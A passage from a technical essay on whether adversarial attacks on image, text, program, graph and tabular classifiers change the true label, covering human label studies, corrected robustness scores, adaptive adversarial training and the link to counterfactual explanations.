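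The clearest worked example comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), in which Bartoldson and three colleagues trained the most robust CIFAR-10 model up to then. The model correctly classified 93.68% of the 10,000 unaltered test images, and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

Three members of the team then labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images that the model got wrong, choosing one of the ten classes for each and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

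For 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, because the attack added features of birds, deer or dogs. They call the rest ambiguous, because no object is clear in them.

Removing all 727 images changes the score from

$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000} = 73.71\% \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000-727} = \frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273} = 79.49\%$$

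A tester could rescore the deceptive images instead of removing them. The model agreed with most of the people on these, so its answers are correct under criterion B. Scoring those 284 images as correct and removing only the other 443 gives 7,655/9,557, or 80.1%.

The team also estimated human accuracy on the same test at 90.46% for all the attacked images and 96.46% with the invalid ones removed. But the three people saw only the 2,629 failures, and gave the original label to about 64% of them on average. The estimate assumes they would have labeled all the other 7,371 correctly. If they had missed 2% of those, the first figure would drop to about 89.0%. The estimate also doesn't measure human robustness, since the attack was designed to fool the network and not people.

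### A predicted ceiling near 90%

A separate calculation in the same study also comes out at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters in the network and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains, and the fit puts it at 0.48. A straight line fitted to their results converts loss to accuracy:

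$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times 0.48 \approx 89.8\%$$

So even unlimited training would leave about a tenth of the images misclassified. (Getting to human level would take around 10³⁰ operations, which they put at roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.)

They suggest that invalid images explain the ceiling, since people also fail on about a tenth of the attacked images. This is plausible, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. A second formula they fitted gives E = 0.52, which the same line converts to 86.8%. The line also extrapolates far beyond their data, because none of their models scored much above 74%. The human figure depends on the 7,371 images that nobody checked.

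Another problem with the explanation is that invalid images limit how often a model can agree with people, not its standard score. The certified MNIST model kept the original answer on nearly all the altered digits, including those that people now read differently. A CIFAR-10 model that did the same could score above 90.46% by giving answers that people would call wrong.

### Only the failures were checked

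The correction removes images from the denominator but not the numerator, so it can only raise the score. Nobody inspected the 7,371 images counted as correct. Some may be invariance-based examples, like the altered MNIST digits, and a consistent correction would remove those too.

Nobody knows how many of the successes changed their label. If 5% did, to take an illustrative figure, that would be 369 images, and the corrected score would be 7,002/8,904, or 78.64%.

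| Assumed share of successes with a changed label | Successes removed | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 79.49% |
| 5% | 369 | 78.64% |
| 10% | 737 | 77.72% |
| 27.7%, the same as among the failures | 2,038 | 73.71% |

In the last row, the correction disappears. Under criterion B, the same 5% has a larger effect because those 369 images count as errors instead of dropping out. The 80.1% from rescoring would fall to 76.2%.

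Removing an image can also overstate the model's robustness. An attack reports one altered version of each image, but the limit allows a vast number of others. If people see the reported version of a horse as a dog, the model may still misclassify another version within 8/255 that people see as a horse. If that were true of half the 727 images, that half would count as failures, and the score would be about 76.5%.

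The model misclassified 632 of the test images before any attack, and these make up almost a quarter of its 2,629 failures. *SCOOTER* avoids counting such errors by starting from photographs that the model classifies correctly, partly so that attackers don't get some adversarial examples "for free". CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some of the 632 may have been hard for people too. The three raters also labeled the unaltered versions, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked ones, so the attack clearly caused most of their errors. But the study doesn't report how many of the 727 images would have failed the validity rule before the attack.

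### The raters and the attacked model

All three raters were on the research team, so they knew what the study was about. There is no sign that this biased them, but outside raters would have been more convincing. The team has put some of the images in an online quiz so that other people can add their answers.

The wording of the instructions may matter more. Raters saw the heading "Guess the perturbed image!" and an instruction to choose low confidence if the label was very hard to deduce. Someone who knows that an attack has altered an image may try to work out what it used to show, which would make too many images count as valid. GPT-4's instructions didn't mention attacks. When the team tried a version that did, GPT-4's accuracy on a sample rose by about 5%.

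Like the wording, the validity rule suggests that 727 is too low. If one person confidently answers "horse" and the other two confidently answer "dog", the image counts as a valid horse, whereas a majority rule would reject it. However, the 632 images that were already misclassified suggest that 727 may be too high as a count of labels the attack changed.

The 727 images are also specific to one model. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the benchmark the images that AutoAttack can make invalid. But AutoAttack changes images differently for each network it attacks, and the type of network affects whether people's labels change. A single shortened test set would therefore leave out images that another model misclassified even though people's labels had not changed, and keep others whose labels changed only when that model was attacked.

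### A fairer correction

A tester can check a sample from both groups instead of every failure. Let s be the number of successes and m the number of failures. If a is the share of successes whose label changed and b the share of failures, then

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{s(1-a)}{s(1-a) + m(1-b)}$$

1. Save an altered version of every test image, including those on which the attack failed. For these, keep the version that brought the model closest to a wrong answer.

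2. Draw perhaps 300 images at random from the successes and 300 from the failures. Run a label study on them in the way already described, with people from outside the project who don't know which group an image came from.

3. Apply the same agreement rule to both groups, keeping images with no agreed label separate.

4. For each failure that lost its label, attack the original again within the same limit, this time penalising changes that seem to alter what it shows. If people still give the new version its original label and the model gets it wrong, count the image as an ordinary failure.

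5. Report the uncorrected score, a, b and the corrected score, along with a version that scores relabelled images against their new label.

Samples of this size are good enough. If the label had changed in 15 of the 300 successes, the true share would probably be between 3% and 8%. With Bartoldson's figures for the failures, the corrected score would be between about 78.1% and 79.0%. Uncertainty about b would widen this range somewhat.

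Label changes that the attack didn't happen to produce still need the separate search described earlier.

### Outdated labels in training

Adversarial training can teach a model labels that no longer fit the images, even when perturbations are limited to 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues show one example, in which a weaker attack of the kind used in training makes a horse look like something between a horse and a dog. They suggest removing such images from training as well, but one example doesn't show how common they are.

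Outdated labels are probably more common at larger limits, but they can't explain every failure there. Addepalli and colleagues compared networks trained at 8/255 and 16/255. With standard adversarial training, the larger limit raised accuracy under a strong 16/255 attack from 16% to 27%. With TRADES, a variant that trains the model to give similar outputs for altered and unaltered images, it lowered that accuracy from 19% to 10%. Outdated labels alone would not make a model worse at keeping the original label, because the training rewards keeping it.

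### Oracle-aligned adversarial training, step by step

Ideally, a model would keep its answer when the human label survives and change it to match when the label changes. Where people see no class, any answer would do. Addepalli and colleagues set out these goals, and their method, outlined earlier, tries to approximate them. With a final limit of 16/255, the full procedure is as follows:

1. For the first quarter of training, attack the images at 4/255. After that, raise the limit steadily until it reaches 16/255 at the end.

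2. Until the limit reaches 12/255, train the network to give similar outputs for the altered and unaltered versions of each image. The researchers treat changes up to this size as imperceptible.

3. From then on, alternate between two kinds of training step. In the first kind, attack the image at a reference limit of 16/255 or more, then scale the change back to the current limit. Train the network to match a mixture of its outputs for the unaltered image and for the strongly altered one.

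4. In the second kind, penalise the attack for LPIPS distance, and train the network to give the same output as for the unaltered image.

5. Throughout, also train the network to give the recorded label for the unaltered image.

Suppose the network gives an unaltered frog 90% for "frog" and 5% for "deer", and gives the strongly altered version 20% and 70%. If the mixture puts a weight of 0.7 on the first output, the target is

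$$\text{frog: } 0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 69\%, \qquad \text{deer: } 0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 70\% = 24.5\%$$

The network still learns that this is mostly a frog, but it no longer has to ignore the deer.

On a large network, the method raised accuracy at 8/255 to 58.04%, from 56.17% for the best earlier method. At 16/255, under attacks that tend to preserve the label, accuracy rose from 30.87% to 35.31%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 85.3%. The improvement was largest for high-contrast images, which seem to keep their labels under larger changes.

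The researchers also switched off both the mixed target and the LPIPS penalty on a smaller network, leaving something close to ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80.2% to 77.2%, but accuracy under a strong 16/255 attack rose from 22.7% to 24.9%. The full method may have scored lower under attack because it stops a model from keeping outdated labels, while the score still uses the original ones, or because it makes the model a little less robust. Human labels for the attacked images could show which explanation is right, but the researchers didn't collect any.

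Some of the mixed targets will also be wrong, given the gap that Reznik and colleagues found between robust networks and people.

### A separate limit for each image

The smallest change that alters the human label varies between images, so another approach is to give each training image its own limit on the size of the attack. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed this in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019). For roughly the first ten passes through the data, every image has the same limit. After that, the algorithm attacks each image at its own limit, then lowers the limit if the attack fools the model and raises it if the attack fails.

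MMA, another method of this kind, looks for the shortest perturbation that makes the model fail and uses its length as the limit. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) replaces this search with a preset formula that assigns larger limits to images on which the model is already robust. The paper also notes that MMA did not beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

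Two related methods stop the attack early instead of setting a limit. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops once the model has misclassified the image a certain number of times. ATES stops once the model's preference for a wrong class exceeds a threshold. Both allow stronger attacks as training goes on. Addepalli and colleagues compared them on a small network:

| Training method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Attacks that tend to keep the label, 16/255 |
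|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 79.4% | 48.7% | 25.4% |
| FAT | 84.4% | 48.1% | 23.2% |
| ATES | 81.0% | 49.1% | 26.4% |
| Oracle-aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% |

FAT did best on unaltered images, but neither early-stopping method did much for robustness.

All these methods set the limit or stopping point by when the model's label changes, not when people's does, so the limit is too small where the model is oversensitive and too large where it is insensitive. Suppose people would still recognise a high-contrast truck after a change of 40/255, but the model fails at 4/255. A method that adapts to the model will train on the truck at about 4/255, although the model should learn to withstand much larger changes. Now suppose people start to see a deer in a low-contrast frog at 12/255, while the model still labels it "frog" at 20/255. The method will raise the limit to 20/255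 and train the model to label a deer as a frog.

A limit based on human labels would avoid this, but nobody can collect them for a whole training set. Contrast might serve as a rough substitute. A developer could ask people to label a few hundred altered images, estimate how the safe limit varies with contrast, and use that estimate to set limits for the remaining images.

### What the leaderboards do now

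In May 2026, the RobustBench table by Croce and colleagues still ranked Bartoldson's model first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with its uncorrected score of 73.71%. *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies that network after training, was second with 73.10%. Bunzel (2026) reports 75.28% for the modified network in *VanillaBench*. RobustBench uses the lowest accuracy under any accepted attack, so its lower figure for that network probably comes from an attack stronger than AutoAttack.

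Some higher scores are not in the table. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% for a transformer trained largely on generated images, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. These leading scores are within about two points of each other, whereas removing invalid images raised Bartoldson's score by almost six. If the share of invalid images varies even moderately between models, correcting every score could change the models' ranking.

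RobustBench has no step in which people look at the attacked images. Someone who submits a model runs the standard attack on the test set and reports the resulting accuracy. Others can then submit stronger attacks that lower the score, but the benchmark has no procedure for showing that some of the model's failures or successes were invalid.

The curves proposed in *Adversarial Frontiers* may make the problem worse. The paper ranks models by summing how far their curves fall below the best result at each limit across the whole range. A model therefore scores better by keeping the original label, even at limits where people would no longer use it.

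Recent human studies don't fill the gap. Zimmerli and colleagues didn't use their raters' labels to remove individual images, and the *SCOOTER* team didn't collect labels.

The closest thing to a filter for changed labels is in *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on generated images with increasing amounts of snow or a stronger cartoon style. People mark whether each image shows the intended class, partly shows it or doesn't show it, and the benchmark uses their answers to test automatic filters. Their instructions are to ignore whether the image looks realistic, which suits a label check. But they see the name of the intended class above the image, so they may accept images that they would have named differently. The images also aren't adversarial. An automatic filter that works on these images could fail on attacked ones, because a perturbation that fools the classifier may fool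 the filter too.

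## Checking altered text and other non-image data

A pixel can change by an amount too small to see, but every edit to a sentence changes the letters on the page, so text has no exact equivalent of an imperceptible change. Adding a single word can also reverse the label, as when "not" turns a film review from praise into a complaint.

### Two synonyms for one word

Developers often test sentiment classifiers by having them label short film reviews as positive or negative. One such review reads "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". BERT, a language model trained to classify these reviews, correctly labeled it negative.

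Suppose an attacker replaces "hardly" with "scarcely" in the phrase "hardly memorable". The review's meaning stays the same, so the model is wrong if it now classifies the review as positive. An actual attack replaced "hardly" with "just", and the model switched to "positive" with 99.8% confidence. The two words are close to synonyms in "she had hardly sat down", but "hardly memorable" is a complaint and "just memorable" is faint praise. The new review is no longer clearly negative, though readers would probably disagree about it because "ho-hum" still sounds bored.

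Each swap changes one word out of eight, so a limit on the number of changed words can't distinguish between them. The same attack changed a description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model's label switched from positive to negative, as most readers' would, and this counted as a successful attack.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes both of these examples. It lists four things an attacker may need from altered text: the same meaning, correct grammar, few changed characters, and nothing that makes a reader suspicious. Text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its label, but the paper gives an exception. If the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the label without changing the meaning. It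 is much more common for an edit to change the meaning but keep the label, as when a review's sentiment stays the same after the film's plot is moved from Paris to Rome.

### How word-substitution attacks try to keep the meaning

The attack in these examples, TextFooler, ranks the words of a text by how much they influence the model's answer, then replaces them in that order with near-synonyms until the answer changes. GeneticAttack, an earlier method, uses an evolutionary search to find a good combination of replacements. Both rely on automatic checks to preserve the meaning.

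The first check uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The similarity of two words with embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, which puts "good" near "bad". Both attacks therefore use embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. TextFooler accepts a replacement with a similarity of at least 0.5, and GeneticAttack requires 0.75.

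TextFooler also compares the whole text before and after words are replaced, using a sentence encoder that turns each version into one list of numbers. This can catch a replacement that doesn't fit its context. In a long review, though, swapping one word may barely change the encoding, even if that word determines the sentiment.

A grammar checker is a third option. Morris and colleagues ran one called LanguageTool on the output of both attacks and found that the attacks had added grammatical errors to 38% of the altered texts (50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack). Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick".

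### Success rates after matching the checks to people

Morris and colleagues then asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning of the original, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, so people were generally unsure about the first and leaned towards disagreeing about the second. The wording of the question matters because people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings to texts that share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

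In further ratings, people generally agreed that the meaning survived when swapped words had a similarity of at least 0.9 and whole texts at least 0.98. The researchers added these thresholds and the grammar checker to TextFooler and ran it again.

| Reviews | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films, long) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
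| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (films, one sentence) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Success fell by more than 70 percentage points on all three datasets and on two others that test logical inference. The word threshold caused most of the drop. Removing it raised success on the one-sentence reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

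The results show that TextFooler rarely succeeds when it has to preserve meaning. They don't show that more than 70% of its examples had changed their label. People judged whether the meaning was the same, which is a stricter requirement than the same sentiment, and the new thresholds also reject many harmless swaps. Measuring how often TextFooler changes the label requires asking people to label the examples.

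### Why the score on unaltered texts matters

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews. They then asked 378 people to each label five altered reviews and five unaltered ones as positive or negative. Nobody saw two versions of the same review. The participants gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the unaltered ones.

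People disagreed with the recorded label of 28% of the altered reviews, but also with that of 11% of the untouched ones. As with Papernot's altered digits, the attacks can account only for the difference, about 17 percentage points.

That gap still isn't the share of reviews with a new label. Let c be the share of reviews that an attack spoiled. If all of these now expressed the opposite sentiment, and people read them as accurately as ordinary reviews, then

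$$0.8878\,(1-c) + 0.1122\,c = 0.7186, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c \approx 22\%$$

If the spoiled reviews were instead so garbled that people guessed, they would still have received the expected label half the time. Replacing 0.1122 with 0.5 gives a c of about 44%. The study's data don't show which assumption is closer to the truth, because most reviews probably got only one or two answers, too few for a majority label.

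The nine attacks differed a great deal.

| How the attack finds replacements | Share of answers with the expected label |
|---|---|
| A language model fills the gap | BAE 55.4%, CLARE 55.4%, BERTAttack 71.1% |
| Evolutionary search | PSO 63.5%, FGA 84.2%, IGA 87.5% |
| Greedy search, one word at a time | PWWS 74.8%, TextFooler 85.9%, Kuleshov 86.8% |
| No attack | 88.78% |

The low scores in the first row are unsurprising, because a language model filling the gap in "the acting was ___" picks words that fit the sentence, and "dreadful" fits as well as "superb". With two possible answers, 55% is close to what guessing would produce.

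TextFooler's 85.9% is barely below the score for unaltered reviews, although the people who rated its texts for Morris and colleagues were unsure whether the meaning had been preserved. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of TextFooler's changes alter a review's meaning without altering its sentiment. Someone who needs to preserve only the sentiment could use looser thresholds than 0.9 and 0.98.

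Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that people suspected a computer of altering 60% of the attacked reviews, compared with 21% of the others. Changing more words made people more suspicious but had no clear effect on whether they gave the expected label. The grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while people who saw both versions reported new errors in 40.6%. A clean result from a grammar checker is therefore weak evidence that readers will find nothing wrong.

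### Filtering a whole benchmark by hand

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used human labels to decide which altered texts to keep. They applied 14 attack methods to GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Before checking altered texts, annotators had to label 20 ordinary ones and get at least 85% right. Five annotators then labelled each altered text, and the team kept it only if at least four gave it the original text's label.

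According to the paper's summary, around 90% of the altered texts either changed meaning or misled the annotators. The details don't support such a high figure, because most of the rejected texts never reached an annotator. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of them for changing too many words or for failing to fool two other models, and a text that fools only one model may still have a correct label.

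Of the texts that people did see, the team rejected 30% to 40% because too few annotators agreed and another 20% to 30% because the agreed label had changed, so roughly a third to a half passed. This is still a poor result for the attacks, but some unaltered texts would fail the same rule. If each annotator independently matched the recorded label 88.78% of the time, about 10% of unaltered texts would get fewer than four matching answers out of five.

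The attack with the best results was TextBugger, which introduces misspellings such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Annotators agreed with one another much more often about its texts than about texts with swapped synonyms. Readers can usually recover a misspelled word, even though the error is easy to notice, whereas a synonym that reads smoothly may change the meaning of the sentence without their noticing.

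### Two checks from 2026

Many researchers still check text attacks on small samples. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack for when the attacker sees only the model's answer and can query it a limited number of times. Ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 altered reviews from each of two datasets. They gave the original label 70.4% of the time for one-sentence reviews and 90.6% for the long IMDB reviews. The best of the four rival attacks scored 67.5% and 88.6%.

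Guo and colleagues conclude that their attack fools the model while preserving the original meaning. This is believable for the long reviews, since reviewers usually state their verdict more than once in 200 words, and a few swaps won't reverse it. For the short reviews, almost 30% of the answers didn't match, and they report no human score for the unaltered reviews, so readers can't tell how much of the mismatch the attack caused. The lead over the best rival on short reviews is also small, at 2.9 points, or about one and a half reviews out of 50.

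The same paper does have a baseline for GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an additional judge. GPT-4o gave the recorded label to 91.5% of the unaltered short reviews but only 66.2% of the altered ones. (The attack was allowed fewer queries in this test, so the 66.2% isn't directly comparable with the volunteers' 70.4%.) The 25-point drop could mean that many labels had changed or that the alterations had fooled GPT-4o. The second explanation is plausible because the attack was also run against a GPT-4o model and succeeded on 72% of the short reviews.

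*EST-PRM*, the test of models that grade step-by-step reasoning (process reward models), uses a more careful human check and a different standard of correctness. Developers want these models' scores to reflect whether the reasoning is correct, and software can check the final answer against the known solution. *EST-PRM* alters solutions in three ways that should leave correctness unchanged: adding redundant steps, reordering steps that don't depend on one another, and inserting phrases such as "clearly".

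The three annotators who checked the sample of 500 were graduate researchers who didn't know the models' scores or which kind of change to expect. They checked whether the final answer was the same and whether the reasoning still held. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). They judged 3.6% of the solutions with added steps to be invalid, compared with 1.1% of those with added phrases and 11.3% of those with reordered steps.

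The team could remove only the invalid solutions in this sample. If the sample was representative, about one in nine of the unchecked reordered solutions is also invalid. Reordering also did the most damage to one model, Math-Shepherd, reducing the correlation between its scores and correctness from 0.38 to 0.23. Some of that drop may be appropriate, since an argument whose steps no longer follow should get a lower score.

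### Language models as judges of unchanged meaning

Reading hundreds of text pairs is slow, so researchers increasingly give the job to a language model and check it against people on a sample. They often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two judges agree on a share p_o of the items and would agree on p_e by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

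In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and a language model judged whether 150 altered texts had kept their meaning. The model agreed with each person (kappa of 0.68 and 0.64) about as well as the people agreed with each other (0.63). But a kappa of 0.63 also shows that the people often disagreed about what counts as the same meaning.

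*Brittlebench* (2026) compared GPT-4o with three expert annotators on a five-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts' rounded average 83% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.68 (the weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones). Of 2,400 reworded test questions, GPT-4o marked only five as changed in meaning.

Kappa can mislead when almost every item passes. If two judges each reject 2 texts out of 100, but not the same ones, they agree on 96. By chance they would agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or 96.08%, so kappa is slightly below zero even though they rarely disagree. Raw agreement is no better a guide, because a judge that approved every text without reading it would agree with either of them 98% of the time.

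A tester needs to know how many changed labels a judge would catch, and neither number measures this. The tester can collect a sample in which people have confirmed that a good share of the labels changed, then count how many of those the judge flags. As with altered images, the sample should come from the attack being tested. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a language model may replace human annotators.

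### Programs that must still run

Some kinds of data are labeled by what they do rather than by how people perceive them. A phone app, for example, is malicious because of its behavior. If an attacker's changes stop it from working, the app is harmless, and a detector that lets it through has made no error. *DMLDroid* (2025) points out that this happens easily, because removing a single call to the operating system can break a program, whereas changing one pixel doesn't change an image's content.

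The human label gives way to behaviour here, but no general method can decide whether two programs always behave the same. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore define equivalence relative to a set of automated tests, Υ. A program z and its altered version z' count as equivalent if

$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![z']\!]^{\tau} \quad\text{for every test } \tau \in \Upsilon$$

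where the double brackets stand for what the program does during test τ. They leave one requirement to people, which is whether the altered program would look genuine to an analyst who inspected it.

The definition is useful only if the tests for it are reliable. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android malware detectors. Most of the researchers had checked that the altered app installed, and some also launched it, but in two papers they checked only that the app could be packaged again. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an attack can break it while the app still installs and opens normally. Scano and colleagues found that weak tests had led researchers to overestimate attack success considerably. Their own test compares the logs and system calls of the original and altered apps as they run.

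Programs don't always behave the same way twice, so this check also needs a baseline. *Tarallo* (2025) ran each original and each altered program five times in an isolated environment and found the same behaviour in 89% of cases. The paper suggests that some of the remaining differences may have been due to chance. Comparing the original's five runs shows how much variation to expect, just as unaltered reviews serve as the baseline in a study of text.

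### Graphs, where a few links can change the right answer

A graph is a set of items with links between them, such as scientific papers and their citations. A model might predict each paper's field from its text and links. Attackers add or remove links, and researchers usually limit the number of changes. Nobody can tell by looking at a large graph whether a paper's field still seems the same.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* replaces the human label with a calculation. The researchers generated artificial graphs with two classes, setting the chance of a link at 0.63% for two items in the same class and 0.15% for two in different classes. They used these chances and each item's other features to compute its most likely class, and counted the label as changed when that class changed.

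Each link to a known member of a class multiplies the odds of that class by about 4.2 (0.63/0.15). If we ignore its other features, an item with three links to class A belongs to A with odds of roughly 74 to 1. If an attacker adds four links to class B, the odds become about 4 to 1 in favour of B. Most items have only a few links, so an attacker can do this even under a small limit on added links.

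| Links added to the other class | Features alone 68% accurate | Features alone 93% accurate | Features alone 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Two more than the item had | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The table shows the share of items whose most likely class changed. Three added links change almost half the labels when the features carry little information about the class, but they have little effect when the features nearly determine it.

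The researchers then measured how much of the models' robustness came from keeping the same answer after the true label had changed. For one common type of network, on graphs with weak features, the share was 30% under a weak attack and 11% under a strong one. Under strong attacks, the models ranked in the same order whether or not the researchers accounted for changed labels, but under weak attacks the order sometimes differed. A tester who can't compute true labels should therefore at least use a strong attack.

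This method has two limits. First, real graphs don't come with known link probabilities, so the evidence from them is indirect. On a real citation graph, the typical prediction for a paper with a single link stayed the same through more than ten changes to its links, which looks excessive but doesn't prove that any label changed. Second, the most likely class isn't always the true one. A paper on genetics is still about genetics after somebody adds four misleading citations. The calculation gives the class a careful observer should infer from the altered graph, which is the right standard for judging a model's reasoning but not for deciding whether an attacker has hidden the true class.

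### Records in a table

Tables of numbers raise a more basic problem, because many alterations produce records that could never exist. A summary of network traffic might list the number of packets, the total bytes and the average packet size. An attack that changes only the average makes the record inconsistent. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds of rule for excluding such records: some values can't change, some must be of a certain type, such as whole numbers, and some must have a fixed relation to others. Software can check these rules once an expert in the field has written them down.

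An altered record that passes the rules is possible, but its label may no longer be right. In traffic data, the true label is whether the computer that sent the traffic was infected, and no computer sent the altered record. If an attack changes every value until the record matches ordinary browsing, the record is valid, but there is no longer any reason to call it malicious.

Researchers can avoid this problem by altering the object itself and measuring it again. For network traffic, this means changing how an infected computer communicates, recording the new traffic and confirming that the malware still works. This can be slow. In the 2022 study's malware experiment, altering real programs took about 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for altering their lists of features.

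Invalid records can still be useful for training. For infected network traffic, the researchers found that training on unrealistic examples protected a model effectively against realistic attacks. For malware, such training helped little or not at all, apparently because the unrealistic changes moved the data in different directions from the realistic ones.

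## Telling an adversarial example from a counterfactual explanation

A bank that rejects a loan application can give the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the decision, such as a higher salary. The bank can find one with essentially the same search that an attacker uses to find an adversarial image, and researchers disagree about what distinguishes a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example.

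### One search with two kinds of result

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes the shared problem as

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'),\,y_{\text{des}})$$

Here d(x, x') is the distance between the original input and the altered one, and d' measures how far the model's answer is from the desired answer, y_des. The weight λ sets how much d' counts relative to d. If λ is too small, the objective is lowest when the input is unchanged, so the search raises λ until the model gives the desired answer.

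Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using this search to explain automated decisions. For d, they suggest adding up the changes to all features, after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

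Suppose a bank approves any application that scores at least 0. Each €1,000 of salary adds 0.1 to the score, and each outstanding loan subtracts 0.5. An applicant who scores −0.5 needs either €5,000 more in salary or one fewer loan. If the median absolute deviation (MAD) is €10,000 for salaries and 1 for loans, dividing each change by its MAD gives a distance of 0.5 for the salary and 1 for the loan. The search returns the salary change because its distance is smaller, and the bank can tell the applicant that earning €5,000 more would have led to approval.

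Suppose a simple model classifies images as 3s or 8s using a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with every weight either +0.1 or −0.1. To get a particular 3 classified as an 8, the search has to shift the score by 2. If it minimizes L2 distance, it changes every pixel by the same amount, 2/78.4, or about 0.026 of the range from black to white. (This ignores pixels that are already black or white and can't move further.) The model now classifies the image as an 8, but a person still sees the same 3.

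The choice of distance is partly arbitrary even for loans. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that features rarely share a meaningful scale. Dividing by the median absolute deviation (MAD) lets the formula compare a year of age with €1,000 of income, but it doesn't make the two comparable in practice.

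### Unsuitable distances and unrealistic images

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but gave two reasons why such perturbations make poor explanations. Attackers mostly use distance measures that favour tiny changes to many values, whereas people can more easily follow a change to a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images, so they don't describe a situation that could have arisen. They concluded that researchers need a better way to characterise natural images before relying on counterfactuals to explain decisions about them.

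In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) reject both reasons. On distances, they cite one-pixel attacks, which can usually make a network misclassify an image by changing a single pixel. Similarly, if the digit example used an L1 distance and some weights were slightly larger than the rest, the search would push about 20 pixels across their whole range and leave the others unchanged. People could see and count the specks but would learn nothing about how 3s differ from 8s. On realism, Browne and Swift point out that adversarial images can still fool a model after somebody prints them and photographs the prints with a cheap camera.

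One-pixel attacks show that changing only a few values isn't enough to explain an answer, though another distance measure might still separate adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations. Freiesleben leaves that possibility open but gives a good reason to doubt it. The altered image often looks almost identical to the original, so it would also be very close under a measure that matched human vision, and the search would still find it.

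The reply about realism is weaker. A printed adversarial image is a real object, but Wachter and colleagues asked whether the image resembles those that occur naturally, and a photograph with computed noise added may not.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) report in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that standard gradient-based searches for image counterfactuals are still prone to producing adversarial examples.

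### Whether people can understand the change

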